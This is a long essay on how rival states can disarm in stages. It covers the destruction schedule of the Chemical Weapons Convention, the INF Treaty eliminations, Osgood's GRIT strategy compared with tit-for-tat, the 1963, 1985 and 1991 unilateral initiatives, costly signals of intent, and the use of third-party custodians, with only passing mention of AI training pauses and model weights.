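Thomas Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a United Nations guide to the negotiations, recounts that the United States and Britain in particular would not accept a treaty as simple as the 1972 ban on biological weapons. One reason they gave was that chemical weapons had more military value, and armies had used them repeatedly. States that held chemical weapons therefore cared about how their stocks would be reduced to zero. Belgium's *Order of elimination of chemical weapons stocks* (1986) covered how to compare stocks and how to order their destruction. France's *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987) addressed the ten years during which members would still hold some of their weapons.

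The final text lists four considerations behind the order of destruction: members' security should be undiminished throughout, the early part should build confidence, states should gain experience as they go, and the order should work whatever a stockpile contains and however its owner destroys it. The minimums for Category 1 are as follows.

| Years after the Convention came into force | Minimum destroyed in total | Added since the last deadline | Average per year |
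|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 19% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 55% | 18.3% |

Destroying the first 1 per cent does not significantly reduce any state's security. But to do it, a state must have built a destruction plant, finished testing it by the end of year two, and let inspectors watch it work. A government that has paid for such a plant has given better evidence of its intentions than one that has only signed. The required pace then rises at each deadline, so crews can work slowly while they learn.

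Each state destroys these percentages of its own stock. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, levelling out, the principle behind the order of destruction, means that states with larger stockpiles destroy more each year, so that everyone finishes at the same time. Under the final text, stocks of different sizes can become equal only at zero, although the name suggests that larger stocks first come down to the level of smaller ones. If two states keep to the minimums, one that starts with five times as much agent as the other will still have five times as much at the end of year seven.

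The final deadline is also counted from the same date for every state, the day the Convention came into force. FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996) gives that date as 29 April 1997. A state that joins a few years later therefore has less time to do the same work.

For Categories 2 and 3, states follow a simpler plan in which they start within a year, destroy equal amounts annually and finish by the end of year five. A state that starts as late as permitted destroys a quarter of the total in each of the four remaining years. Equal shares suit work that needs little preparation, and they make any shortfall visible in the first year. The US commentary attributes the shorter deadline to these categories being easier to destroy.

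The order therefore puts the least dangerous weapons first. By the end of year five a state must have destroyed all its empty shells but may still hold 80 per cent of its Category 1 weapons. Deng and Conitzer's rule for disarming quickly instead has players give up early the weapons that would be most tempting to use in an attack. Their players can discard any weapon immediately, whereas states with nerve agent had to build destruction plants first. A schedule that ignored this would have put states that meant to comply in default.

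The annex defines destruction by its result, so each state can choose its own method. The process must turn the chemicals, "in an essentially irreversible way", into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and must leave munitions permanently unusable as such. According to the US commentary, the drafters included "essentially" because a strictly irreversible chemical reaction is nearly impossible. They excluded dumping in water, burial on land and burning in open pits, but a state may reuse the metal from its shells. One common method mixes the agent with water or another chemical to make it less toxic. OPCW's public leaflet *Chemical Weapons Destruction* describes a second treatment, such as burning the products or feeding them to microbes, so that nobody can turn them back into agent. A schedule is affected by which stage counts as the step, because a state that gets credit after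 the first treatment might still be able to reverse it.

### Why so much could wait

A state that did only the minimum would destroy 55 per cent of its Category 1 weapons in the last three years. The technical difficulty of destroying the weapons explains much of this delay. According to the 1996 paper on the FAS website, negotiators wanted complete elimination by a fixed date but had to allow for that difficulty. Security concerns also favoured leaving most of the destruction until late, because a state worried about its rivals could keep most of its stock until it had spent several years watching them destroy some of theirs.

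The disadvantage appears at the end. Suppose two states each start with 100 units. One destroys the minimum required by each deadline, and the other meets one deadline and then stops.

| End of year | Complying state has left | State that stopped at the previous deadline has left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 99 |
| 7 | 55 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 55 |

Until year seven, the complying state always has a significant stockpile, and the gap never exceeds 25 units. In the final phase the gap grows to 55 units, and the complying state ends with nothing left to withhold. A state that has destroyed 45 per cent by year seven can also stop for two years without missing a quota, provided it can destroy the rest in the final year. The other states would learn of the pause from its annual plans and reports and from inspectors, but they could not point to a missed quota until year ten.

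Governments could reduce this exposure without changing the treaty. If both work at the average pace of the last phase, about 18 per cent a year, and each notices within a month when the other stops, neither gets more than about 1.5 per cent ahead. OPCW inspectors normally stay at a plant while it is destroying weapons, so detection within a month is realistic. The drafters could also have added quotas of about 63 per cent at year eight and 82 per cent at year nine, which would have cut the last step from 55 to 18 per cent without requiring a faster average pace in the final phase.

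Other parts of the Convention reduce what a state gains by defaulting in the last phase. Members must stop making chemical weapons and destroy the factories (or, in exceptional cases, convert them), so a defaulter cannot easily add to what it kept. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* also notes that members may not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. This weakens the case for holding so much back, because the remaining stock would have protected a member only if rivals believed that the member would break the treaty after an attack.

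Whether 55 per cent was too much to leave for the last step depends on the weapon. States could accept it for nerve agent, which none of the major powers relied on as their main defence. The largest holders missed the final deadline but eventually finished. A nuclear power would have far more to lose if a rival stopped with 55 per cent of its arsenal left, so it should want a much smaller last step.

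### Which side destroyed more under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty also took both sides to zero, but they started with very unequal stocks. Both had to destroy their shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres) within 18 months and their intermediate-range missiles within three years. The figures below for Soviet and American eliminations come from the inspection agency's history, as recorded by FAS.

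| Missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter-range, due by month 18 | 169 | 957 |
| Intermediate-range, due by month 36 | 677 | 889 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |
| Destroyed by the end of year two | 495 (59%) | 1,646 (89%) |
| Left for year three | 351 | 200 |

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed a thousand more missiles than the United States, and most of the difference came early. In the first 18 months, the Soviet Union had to eliminate 957 shorter-range missiles and the United States 169. The Soviet intermediate-range total includes 80 cruise missiles of a type that had been tested but never deployed, which had to be destroyed within six months. According to a US government fact sheet from International Information Programs, the totals including launchers and support equipment were 5,439 Soviet items and 2,332 American ones.

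The record for the first year is less reliable. The history's tables show all 149 of the old Soviet SS-4s and all 169 American Pershing IAs destroyed in that year, but its text dates the destruction of the last SS-4 to May 1990 and of the last Pershing IA to July 1989, both in the second year. The tables give first-year totals of 1,022 Soviet and 333 American missiles, which are somewhat too high. By the end of the second year, the text and tables agree.

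The negotiators set an interim deadline for the intermediate-range missiles at month 29, 1 November 1990. By then, each side could have no more than 200 warheads on all its intermediate-range missiles and no more than 180 on the deployed ones. Each could have only enough deployed launchers to carry 171 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20s. According to the inspection agency's history, this provision was meant to keep the two forces equal in the final months.

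This ceiling forced both sides to make large cuts late in the schedule. At the end of May 1990, the Soviet Union had 200 SS-20s left, with 600 warheads, and the United States had 351 single-warhead missiles. Within five months, the Soviet Union had to destroy at least 134 more missiles and the United States at least 151. Over the full 29 months, the treaty cut the Soviet intermediate-range force by about 90 per cent, from about 2,100 warheads to 200, and the American force by about 70 per cent, from 677 to 200.

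The last step was therefore small for the Soviet Union and moderate for the United States. If one side had defaulted at month 29, it would have kept at most 200 warheads, and its rival would still have had 200 while deciding how to respond. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that did the minimum still had 55 per cent of its stockpile to destroy at the same stage. The INF negotiators could require more destruction before the last step because missiles are easier to destroy than nerve agent. Soviet crews blew up most of their missiles, and American crews burned out the rocket motors on test stands and crushed the casings.

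The treaty also required both sides to take weapons out of service before destroying them. Each had 90 days to move its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination sites, where they stayed until they were destroyed. A government could have returned the missiles to their bases, but the other side would probably have noticed. Intermediate-range missiles left their bases in complete units, such as an SS-20 regiment or a Pershing II battery. Whole units were easier to track than single missiles, but the rule made the American schedule uneven, with bursts of destruction between periods of preparation. At the end of year two, 128 of the 234 Pershing IIs were still intact.

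Neither side could eliminate a missile until the other's inspectors had arrived. The owner gave 30 days' notice of each round, naming the site and the starting date. The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations between 1988 and 1991. In the first six months each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s this way as American inspectors watched. By the time the Soviet Union blew up its last SS-20s at Kapustin Yar in May 1991, each government had seen for itself how fast the other was disarming, so neither had to rely on a yearly report.

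The agency's history lists missile stages, front sections, launchers and launch canisters among the items to be destroyed, but not the nuclear charges. Each side gave up a way of delivering warheads quickly but kept the material inside them, which limited how irreversible the step was.

### What the end of the treaty undid

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports that he cited Russian violations as a key reason. The dispute centred on a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Both governments suspended their participation in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

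The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, the last of them 28 years before the treaty ended. Leaving the treaty restored the right to build such missiles but did not bring back the destroyed ones, as was also the case with Finland's mines.

New production can still undo some of the gain, and faster than one would expect from those numbers. The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, so both countries could keep making cruise missiles for ships and aircraft. Putting one of these on a truck takes much less time than designing a new missile, which shortened the time needed to restore the whole class. A few dozen accurate modern missiles might also do what once took hundreds. The twice-yearly data exchange ended with the treaty, so neither government now has to declare what it has built, and outsiders can only estimate the totals. A new missile type ends the ban but,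 by number, replaces only a small part of the stock the treaty removed.

### Three ways to divide the cuts

The two treaties divided the destruction differently. A third way, which people often think of first, is for both sides to destroy equal numbers of weapons. Suppose state A has 100 weapons, state B has 40, and they disarm in four stages. The table lists A's holdings first.

| Rule | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
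|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers (10 each per stage) | 100 / 40 | 90 / 30 | 80 / 20 | 70 / 10 | 60 / 0 |
| Equal percentages (25% of the starting stock per stage) | 100 / 40 | 75 / 30 | 50 / 20 | 25 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Common ceiling (40, 25, 10, 0) | 100 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 25 / 25 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

If both sides destroy equal numbers of weapons, B disarms completely while A still has 60, even if neither side defaults. B would accept this schedule only if both sides started with about the same number of weapons, or if both planned to stop well before zero.

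Under the Convention's rule of equal percentages, both sides reach zero together, but B bears most of the risk on the way. If A misses the second stage, A has 75 weapons and B has 20. If B misses it, A has 50 and B has 30, so A is still ahead. A falls behind only if B misses the last stage. A side can also gain by padding its declaration. If B adds 20 worthless weapons to its list, it can scrap them first and reach the halfway mark with 30 good weapons instead of 20. Separate quotas for each type of weapon make padding harder.

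A common ceiling removes the gap at the first stage, and padding gains nothing because the rule counts only the weapons that remain. But A has to destroy 60 weapons while B destroys none, so A will want something in return or a guarantee that B will join in at the second stage. The INF negotiators used this rule at month 29. The Soviet Union made the larger cut to reach the ceiling, but the United States, unlike B, also had to cut.

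## Starting alone to draw a matching response

Rivals may distrust each other too much to negotiate a treaty schedule for destroying weapons. One of them can instead make a limited reduction alone and see how the other responds. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed this idea into a method called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a disarmament group at Harvard that the way rivals match each other's arms build-ups gave some grounds for hope, because they might match reductions too. He published the full plan in 1962.

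### Osgood's rules

Osgood's rules for moving first changed over the years. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) lists ten, starting with the security of the state that moves first. None of its initiatives may reduce its ability to answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage, or cripple its ability to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces. Osgood saw a minimum nuclear deterrent as a secure base from which to take limited risks. Steps should become riskier only as the rival reciprocates, and otherwise continue at about the same size. They should also vary in kind and place, so that the state does not weaken itself in any one area and the rival has several ways to respond.

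Other rules are meant to encourage a response. The state announces each step some time in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to reciprocate in some form. It does not say exactly what it wants back, because that would sound like a demand. Osgood thought nothing softens an opponent more than reciprocating voluntarily. He also thought threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility, so a government has to change its whole policy and control it as tightly as it would a war. He warned against opening with a large, sudden step, because the rival might see it as a lack of confidence and exploit it.

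The last three rules are meant to prove sincerity. The state carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, and continues for a considerable period even if the rival does not respond. Each step should be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible.

In an earlier list from his 1962 book, quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Osgood also required that the rival be unable to predict the kind, place or time of a step before it was announced. The nonproliferation researcher Bidgood notes that by 1980 Osgood was putting much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the rival defaults.

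That protection is incomplete for irreversible steps. Suppose state A, which would lose 10 if it disarmed alone, destroys 1 per cent of its weapons every month while B does nothing. A loses only 0.1 with each step, but after a year it has lost 1.2, more than the most it could lose in the ten-step plan. Osgood's rules require A to keep a minimum force but don't limit how much it may give up above that minimum.

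### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a simpler way to reciprocate. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. As *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* recounts, Anatol Rapoport entered it in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and it won. Programs played 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got none.

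Tit-for-tat is safe because, against an opponent that always defects, it loses one point in the first round and nothing after that. But two rivals that are already defecting, and that each copy the other's last move, will keep defecting forever. And if one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

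A state using GRIT takes another small step after each refusal, which gives the rival more chances to respond. It accepts a response of a different kind or size, so the rival might answer a halt to tests with a cut in troops. But if the rival never responds, the state loses a little at every step, whereas a state using tit-for-tat loses only once.

The two methods differ less when the steps are irreversible, because a state can then respond to a refusal only by stopping. It can either stop at the first refusal or continue for a while.

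### What the experiments found

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) reports the best-known comparison. In the study, 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who was supposedly a single person but in fact followed one of four programmes. The GRIT programme made a general statement of intent, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. A competitive programme made deceptive announcements, a third played tit-for-tat without messages, and the fourth cooperated half the time.

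GRIT drew more cooperation than the other three programmes, and it worked as well on groups as on individuals. This is encouraging because governments decide in groups, which earlier research had found less conciliatory than individuals. GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, but in those rounds all four programmes cooperated every time without announcing it. Either players who had faced GRIT became less cooperative when the announcements stopped, or players who had faced the other programmes caught up when their opponent became reliably cooperative. Both explanations suggest that players responded more to what the opponent was doing at the time than to its record.

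Only the GRIT programme sent messages, so the messages alone might have produced the difference. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) tested this by having eighty people play a six-choice version of the game, described as an arms race, against either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. Communication also made players less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent. But players took advantage of GRIT more often than of tit-for-tat, and Betz suggested that the strategy might need changing to prevent this.

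It might help to show some toughness before making a conciliatory move. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) let 60 women threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty. When a player imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. It then began sending honest promises to cooperate. Players who had faced equal retaliation of 10 points cooperated more at first than those who had faced 5 or 20. The effect faded, and the researchers suspected this was because the opponent never responded when a player exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did not draw significantly less cooperation than one that had retaliated equally.

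Patchen's review, *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987), found that general reciprocity usually works, both in laboratories and between states, when a player also makes unilateral openings to break out of mutual competition.

These games show that many people respond well to an opponent who announces a conciliatory act and then performs it, and that some exploit such an opponent when doing so has no consequences. They are weaker evidence about how much a state can safely destroy. A player who loses a round starts the next with the same options, whereas a state that has scrapped missiles has fewer. Players also see each choice immediately, lose only points, and don't answer to generals, allies or voters. The experiments therefore support announcing steps and keeping promises, and Betz's result supports limiting losses, but none of them can show how large an irreversible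 step should be.

### Kennedy's test suspension, 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy praised Soviet achievements and announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country tested there. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

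The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed these months in *The Kennedy Experiment* and treated them as a real trial of unilateral initiatives. Osgood also counted the episode as an example of GRIT, noting that each side answered most of the other's steps with responses of roughly proportional significance. By autumn the exchange had stalled. In the passages that the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, Etzioni blames excessive public hopes, objections from allies (especially West Germany), and the approaching election year. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington had to match them to preserve the new mood, but doing so risked losing control of the process.

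Osgood's rules explain how a government can get a response from a rival. But the government also has to be ready for a rival that responds eagerly and asks for more than the government wants to give, and the rules do not address this problem.

Probably no one in the White House was following a plan. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed among Kennedy's papers, including a copy that a man in Michigan had sent. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech.

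Other causes help explain the Soviet response. A writer in The New York Review of Books doubted that public opinion alone would have produced the treaty, pointing to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis a few months earlier and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Kennedy also announced in the speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban, so Khrushchev had committed to negotiating before Kennedy spoke.

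Most of what the two governments exchanged was easy to undo. Both had finished long series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so suspending tests required little sacrifice from either in the short run, and either could have resumed within months. The Soviet Union could have restarted its bomber production, and bombers were becoming less important anyway as both countries moved to long-range missiles. The episode is good evidence that reversible steps requiring little sacrifice can quickly improve relations between rivals when both want that. We cannot tell from it whether Khrushchev would have scrapped weapons in response to an irreversible American step.

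### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

The next large attempt came in July 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times, and Soviet scientists let a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The moratorium followed most of Osgood's rules. Gorbachev announced it in advance, began it on time, invited a response, allowed some checking, and continued it for more than eighteen months even though the United States did not join.

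The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the Soviet moratorium. The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda, arguing that the Soviet Union had tested heavily just beforehand and that nobody could reliably verify a ban. It also wanted to test new warheads and research missile defences. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing was fully reversible, as a unilateral US pause in AI training would be. The Soviet Union kept its test site ready and lost a year and a half of experimental data, which it could partly make up later. In return it got attention abroad and some support in the US Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also refrained, but dropped the measure before the October summit. A writer for Air University, the US Air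 Force's centre for professional education, credited Gorbachev's conciliatory approach as a whole with impressive public relations victories. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987, after the moratorium had ended and while relations were improving for many reasons.

Gorbachev failed to get a matching halt because Washington wanted to go on testing whatever Moscow did. In May 1955 the two governments had seemed close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but Evangelista concluded from declassified documents, in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, that the United States did not favour an agreement then either. The two sides were therefore not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. Neither GRIT nor tit-for-tat can draw a response from a government that prefers both sides to keep their weapons. A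 state planning to move first should ask whether its rival would accept the exchange even with complete trust.

### The Bush and Gorbachev initiatives, 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do likewise. Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar pledges. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, confirmed and extended Gorbachev's pledges the next day.

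Some steps were much easier for governments to undo than others. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012) describes crews at the eleven US bomber bases taxiing their aircraft out of the alert areas on the morning after the speech. By evening, for the first time in over thirty years, no American bomber was on alert, but an order could have sent them all back. Withdrawing shells from Europe took months, and dismantling them took about another decade.

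According to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage. The United States did not decide to retire them until 2010, so for almost two decades the navy could have put them back on its ships.

The response was much larger than in 1963. NTI, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. Koch reports that the total US stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history.

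Osgood might have objected to the size of Bush's first step. The step succeeded partly because both governments already wanted these weapons gone. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* attributes Bush's decision to the collapse of the Eastern bloc and to worry that Moscow might lose control of its arsenal. Nuclear shells stationed in West Germany had lost their purpose once the armies they were meant to stop began going home, and in August 1991 a coup in Moscow briefly removed Gorbachev from power. According to Sokov and Potter, Moscow had much the same reasons as Washington. The National Security Archive (2016) adds that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

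### The dispute over compliance

The 1991 pledges were political statements that had no legal force and provided for no inspections. Neither side declared its initial stock of tactical warheads, so outsiders could not check what either had started with or had left.

Governments and analysts have argued about the result ever since. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States accused Russia of "either rejecting or avoiding" commitments that included the 1991 initiatives. Schneider (2018), who quotes this charge, goes further, claiming that essentially all of Russia's ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons violate its arms control commitments. The State Department's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reports that Russia's compliance worsened as relations became more hostile in the 2000s. Russian officials have said that Russia cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters.

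Both accounts could be partly right. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* cites an estimate that Russia had about 1,480 tactical warheads as of mid-2025. The Soviet Union had well over 10,000, so most are gone. Some would have gone anyway, because Soviet warheads had short service lives and Russia could not afford to replace them all. But Russia promised to eliminate all its nuclear warheads for ground forces, and keeping even a few hundred of those would break that promise.

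The United States had little to lose by destroying its artillery shells, because it had no further use for them. It did not regret doing so when Russia defaulted on its last few hundred. It would have been much worse off if it had relied on a promise it could not check and destroyed weapons it needed.

### Proving intent by giving something up

In these three cases, governments mostly gave up things they could restore or no longer wanted. Such steps are safe, but a hostile government could take them too, so they are little proof of good intentions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a state can prove its good intentions only with a gesture that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by making, but that is small enough for a well-meaning state to risk.

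The figures for A and B show when such a gesture exists. Suppose B does not know whether A's government is sincere or bluffing. A sincere government would gain 4 from full mutual disarmament and would prefer that to being the only armed side. A bluffer would gain nothing from mutual disarmament but 6 from being the only armed side, so it plans to default. To win B's trust, A first destroys a share of its weapons without asking B to match it. Destroying the whole arsenal this way would mean a loss of 10 for A. If B is persuaded, the two sides then exchange cuts to the remaining weapons, either all at once or in steps of a tenth of the original arsenal.

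| Share A destroys alone | Sincere A ends with | Bluffer ends with, rest exchanged at once | Bluffer ends with, rest in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| 30% | −0.2 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| 40% | −1.6 | −0.4 | −3.4 |

If the remaining weapons are to be destroyed in a single exchange, no opening gesture can distinguish a sincere government from a bluffer. A bluffer would destroy up to 37.5 per cent of its weapons for the chance to cheat on the remainder, whereas a sincere government would destroy no more than about 28.6 per cent. If the remaining weapons are destroyed in steps of a tenth of the arsenal, a bluffer can gain from cheating on only one step, so it would destroy no more than 6 per cent first. Any gesture between 6 and 28.6 per cent then distinguishes the two. Keeping the later steps small therefore limits what A can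 lose and makes its opening gesture believable.

Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those units, but one meant only for defence could do without them, so the cut was more convincing than an equal reduction in, say, air defences.

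The weak Soviet economy could also explain these cuts. A government that cannot afford its army gives up little by shrinking it, and may want to expand it again when the economy recovers. A unilateral step persuades a rival only if the rival can judge how much the other state gave up. B cannot judge this when A scraps old weapons, because A may only be saving money.

### When the first move gets exploited

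The argument so far assumes that B wants the exchange and needs only to be convinced about A. If B would rather be the only armed side, A's gesture simply strengthens B. When A alone destroys a tenth of its weapons, B gains 0.6 by doing nothing. If B also knows that A will keep going even if B doesn't respond, as Osgood's rules require, it can wait and gain more. Betz's players did this, exploiting GRIT more often than tit-for-tat.

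A rival that matches the early steps may not match later ones. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that nothing in GRIT ensures good behaviour on issues where the stakes are higher and cheating is more tempting. An opening exchange of small cuts shows only that B will match small cuts, so A still needs the later steps of the schedule to be safe without relying on B's response to the early ones.

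Horowitz (1965), in *Unilateral Initiatives*, argued that a step must not be so large that the other state cannot reciprocate. If state A has already given up most of its arsenal, state B gains almost nothing by matching it, because A has little left to withhold or offer.

Whether a first sacrifice draws a matching response therefore depends mostly on why the rival is holding back. If the rival fears being cheated, and can see the step being carried out and judge how much it gives up, the move can start an exchange that would not otherwise begin. If the rival is tempted to take advantage, or does not want the exchange at all, it gains from the move and gives nothing in return. A government seldom knows which kind of rival it faces, so it should choose a first step whose loss it could bear if the rival does not respond.

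### Choosing a first step that one can afford to lose

A state should decide in advance the most it will destroy if its rival never responds, and divide that total into several steps. The total must leave it enough forces to retaliate. A state with 100 missiles that needs 30 to strike back could in principle destroy 70. But its rival may default on the first matched step or have hidden weapons, and the state may have misjudged how many missiles it needs, so 10 is a more sensible limit.

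Within that limit, the steps together must involve a greater loss than a bluffer would accept. In the example, this threshold is 6 per cent of the arsenal when the later steps are each a tenth of it. If A destroys 2 per cent at a time, it passes the threshold at its fourth step. B has good reason to wait until then, because a bluffer could have made the first two steps and still come out ahead. This is a non-psychological reason for the persistence Osgood recommended. A government that plans five steps but loses patience after two has lost 0.4 without showing that it wasn't bluffing.

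If A would have to give up too much to reach the mark, it should offer smaller steps in the later exchange instead of a bolder gesture. If each later step is a twentieth of the arsenal, a bluffer could gain only 0.3, and the mark falls to 3 per cent.

Starting alone is easier to justify with weapons that are useful mainly for attack. Suppose these make up a tenth of A's arsenal, and a sincere government loses 0.2 by destroying them while a bluffer loses the full 1. Destroying them deters bluffers as well as before, but a sincere A now needs only about a 6 per cent chance that B will respond, compared with 28 per cent for weapons it values fully.

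A should announce the date of the cut in advance, as Osgood advised, and invite B's inspectors to watch. Their record would also help A claim credit for the cut in any later treaty.

If the total runs out without a reply, A stops destroying weapons. It can still offer steps it could withdraw, such as a pause in tests or an exchange of visits, which keep the invitation open without adding to A's exposure.

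## Handing material to a third country

State A may have made every cut it can safely make alone and still have had no reply from B. B may want the exchange as much as A does but fear going next. In that case, the two can hand what they are giving up to a third party. In *escrow*, the third party holds an asset and releases, returns or destroys it on conditions the two sides have agreed. The *custodian* is the state or body that holds the asset or takes it over for disposal. A then has to trust the custodian instead of B, so the arrangement helps only if both sides trust the custodian more than they trust each other.

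### Why two distrustful parties need a third

Computer scientists met this problem when they designed sales over the internet, in which one party sends a file and the other a payment. An exchange is fair if both parties get what they bargained for or neither loses anything of value. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that no procedure can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties who may cheat, unless a third party whom both trust takes part. They showed that such a procedure would also solve consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree on one answer. An earlier theorem had shown that no procedure can guarantee consensus when messages can take any length of time and one computer may fail.

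Intuitively, in any fixed list of messages between two parties, some message is the first to give one of them everything it needs to obtain the other's item. The sender of that message has received nothing new, so it still cannot obtain the recipient's item. As in the problem of the last step, the recipient can then stop.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved in *Impossibility results on fair exchange* that fair exchange needs an identified party whom everyone trusts beforehand, even when every message arrives within a known time. Their model also needs one more assumption before an exchange can succeed.

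Physical goods are easier to exchange in some ways. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that someone who gives back a digital item may have kept a copy. A custodian of AI model weights would have this problem, but a state that ships out a tonne of uranium no longer has that tonne. Delivery over a network also takes time, and either party can interrupt it, whereas people can sometimes swap physical things at the same moment. On 10 February 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the spy Rudolf Abel for the pilot Francis Gary Powers on a bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam. The two men crossed at the same time while guards watched from each end, and neither government needed a third party.

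Most disarmament cannot be a simultaneous exchange on a bridge, because weapons and materials lie far apart and take months to move or destroy, and some of what states exchange, such as sanctions relief, has no physical form. The theorem applies to these cases, but it rules out only a guaranteed fair exchange, and states accept some risk. The ten-step plan for A and B approximates a fair exchange without a third party by limiting how much one side gives up before the other reciprocates. A custodian is most useful where the two sides cannot make the steps small enough, or cannot bear the loss of even one.

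The custodian does not have to handle everything. Pagnia and colleagues describe "optimistic" procedures in which the parties deal directly and call on the custodian only if something goes wrong. For example, a party can leave a copy of an item with the custodian, who can supply it if that party defaults. The paper also treats guarantees that the system carries out automatically as stronger than those that need an outside court, and delivering the missing item as stronger than paying compensation for it. States have no court that can compel them, so a custodian's guarantee is only as good as what it can do with the assets it already holds.

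### A custodian for A and B

Let A and B each send their whole arsenal to a third state, C. If both arsenals arrive by the deadline, C destroys them. If B's does not arrive, C sends A's back. The danger to A is now that C sides with B and keeps A's weapons. Let p be the chance that B delivers, and q the chance that C would betray A if B does not deliver. A's expected payoff from sending its weapons is then 4p − 10q(1 − p).

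| Chance that C would betray A | How sure A must be that B will deliver |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 0% | any chance at all |

If C is certain to side with B, A is no better off than in the single exchange. If C would betray A one time in ten, A can start with the same confidence that the ten-step plan required, and the whole exchange takes one step. However, a biased custodian both raises q and lowers p, because B has less reason to deliver if it expects C to favour it.

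A is also unarmed while C holds its weapons. Its restoration time is the time C takes to return them, and C might refuse to move them during a crisis, when A would want them most.

### Who holds, who owns and what triggers the next move

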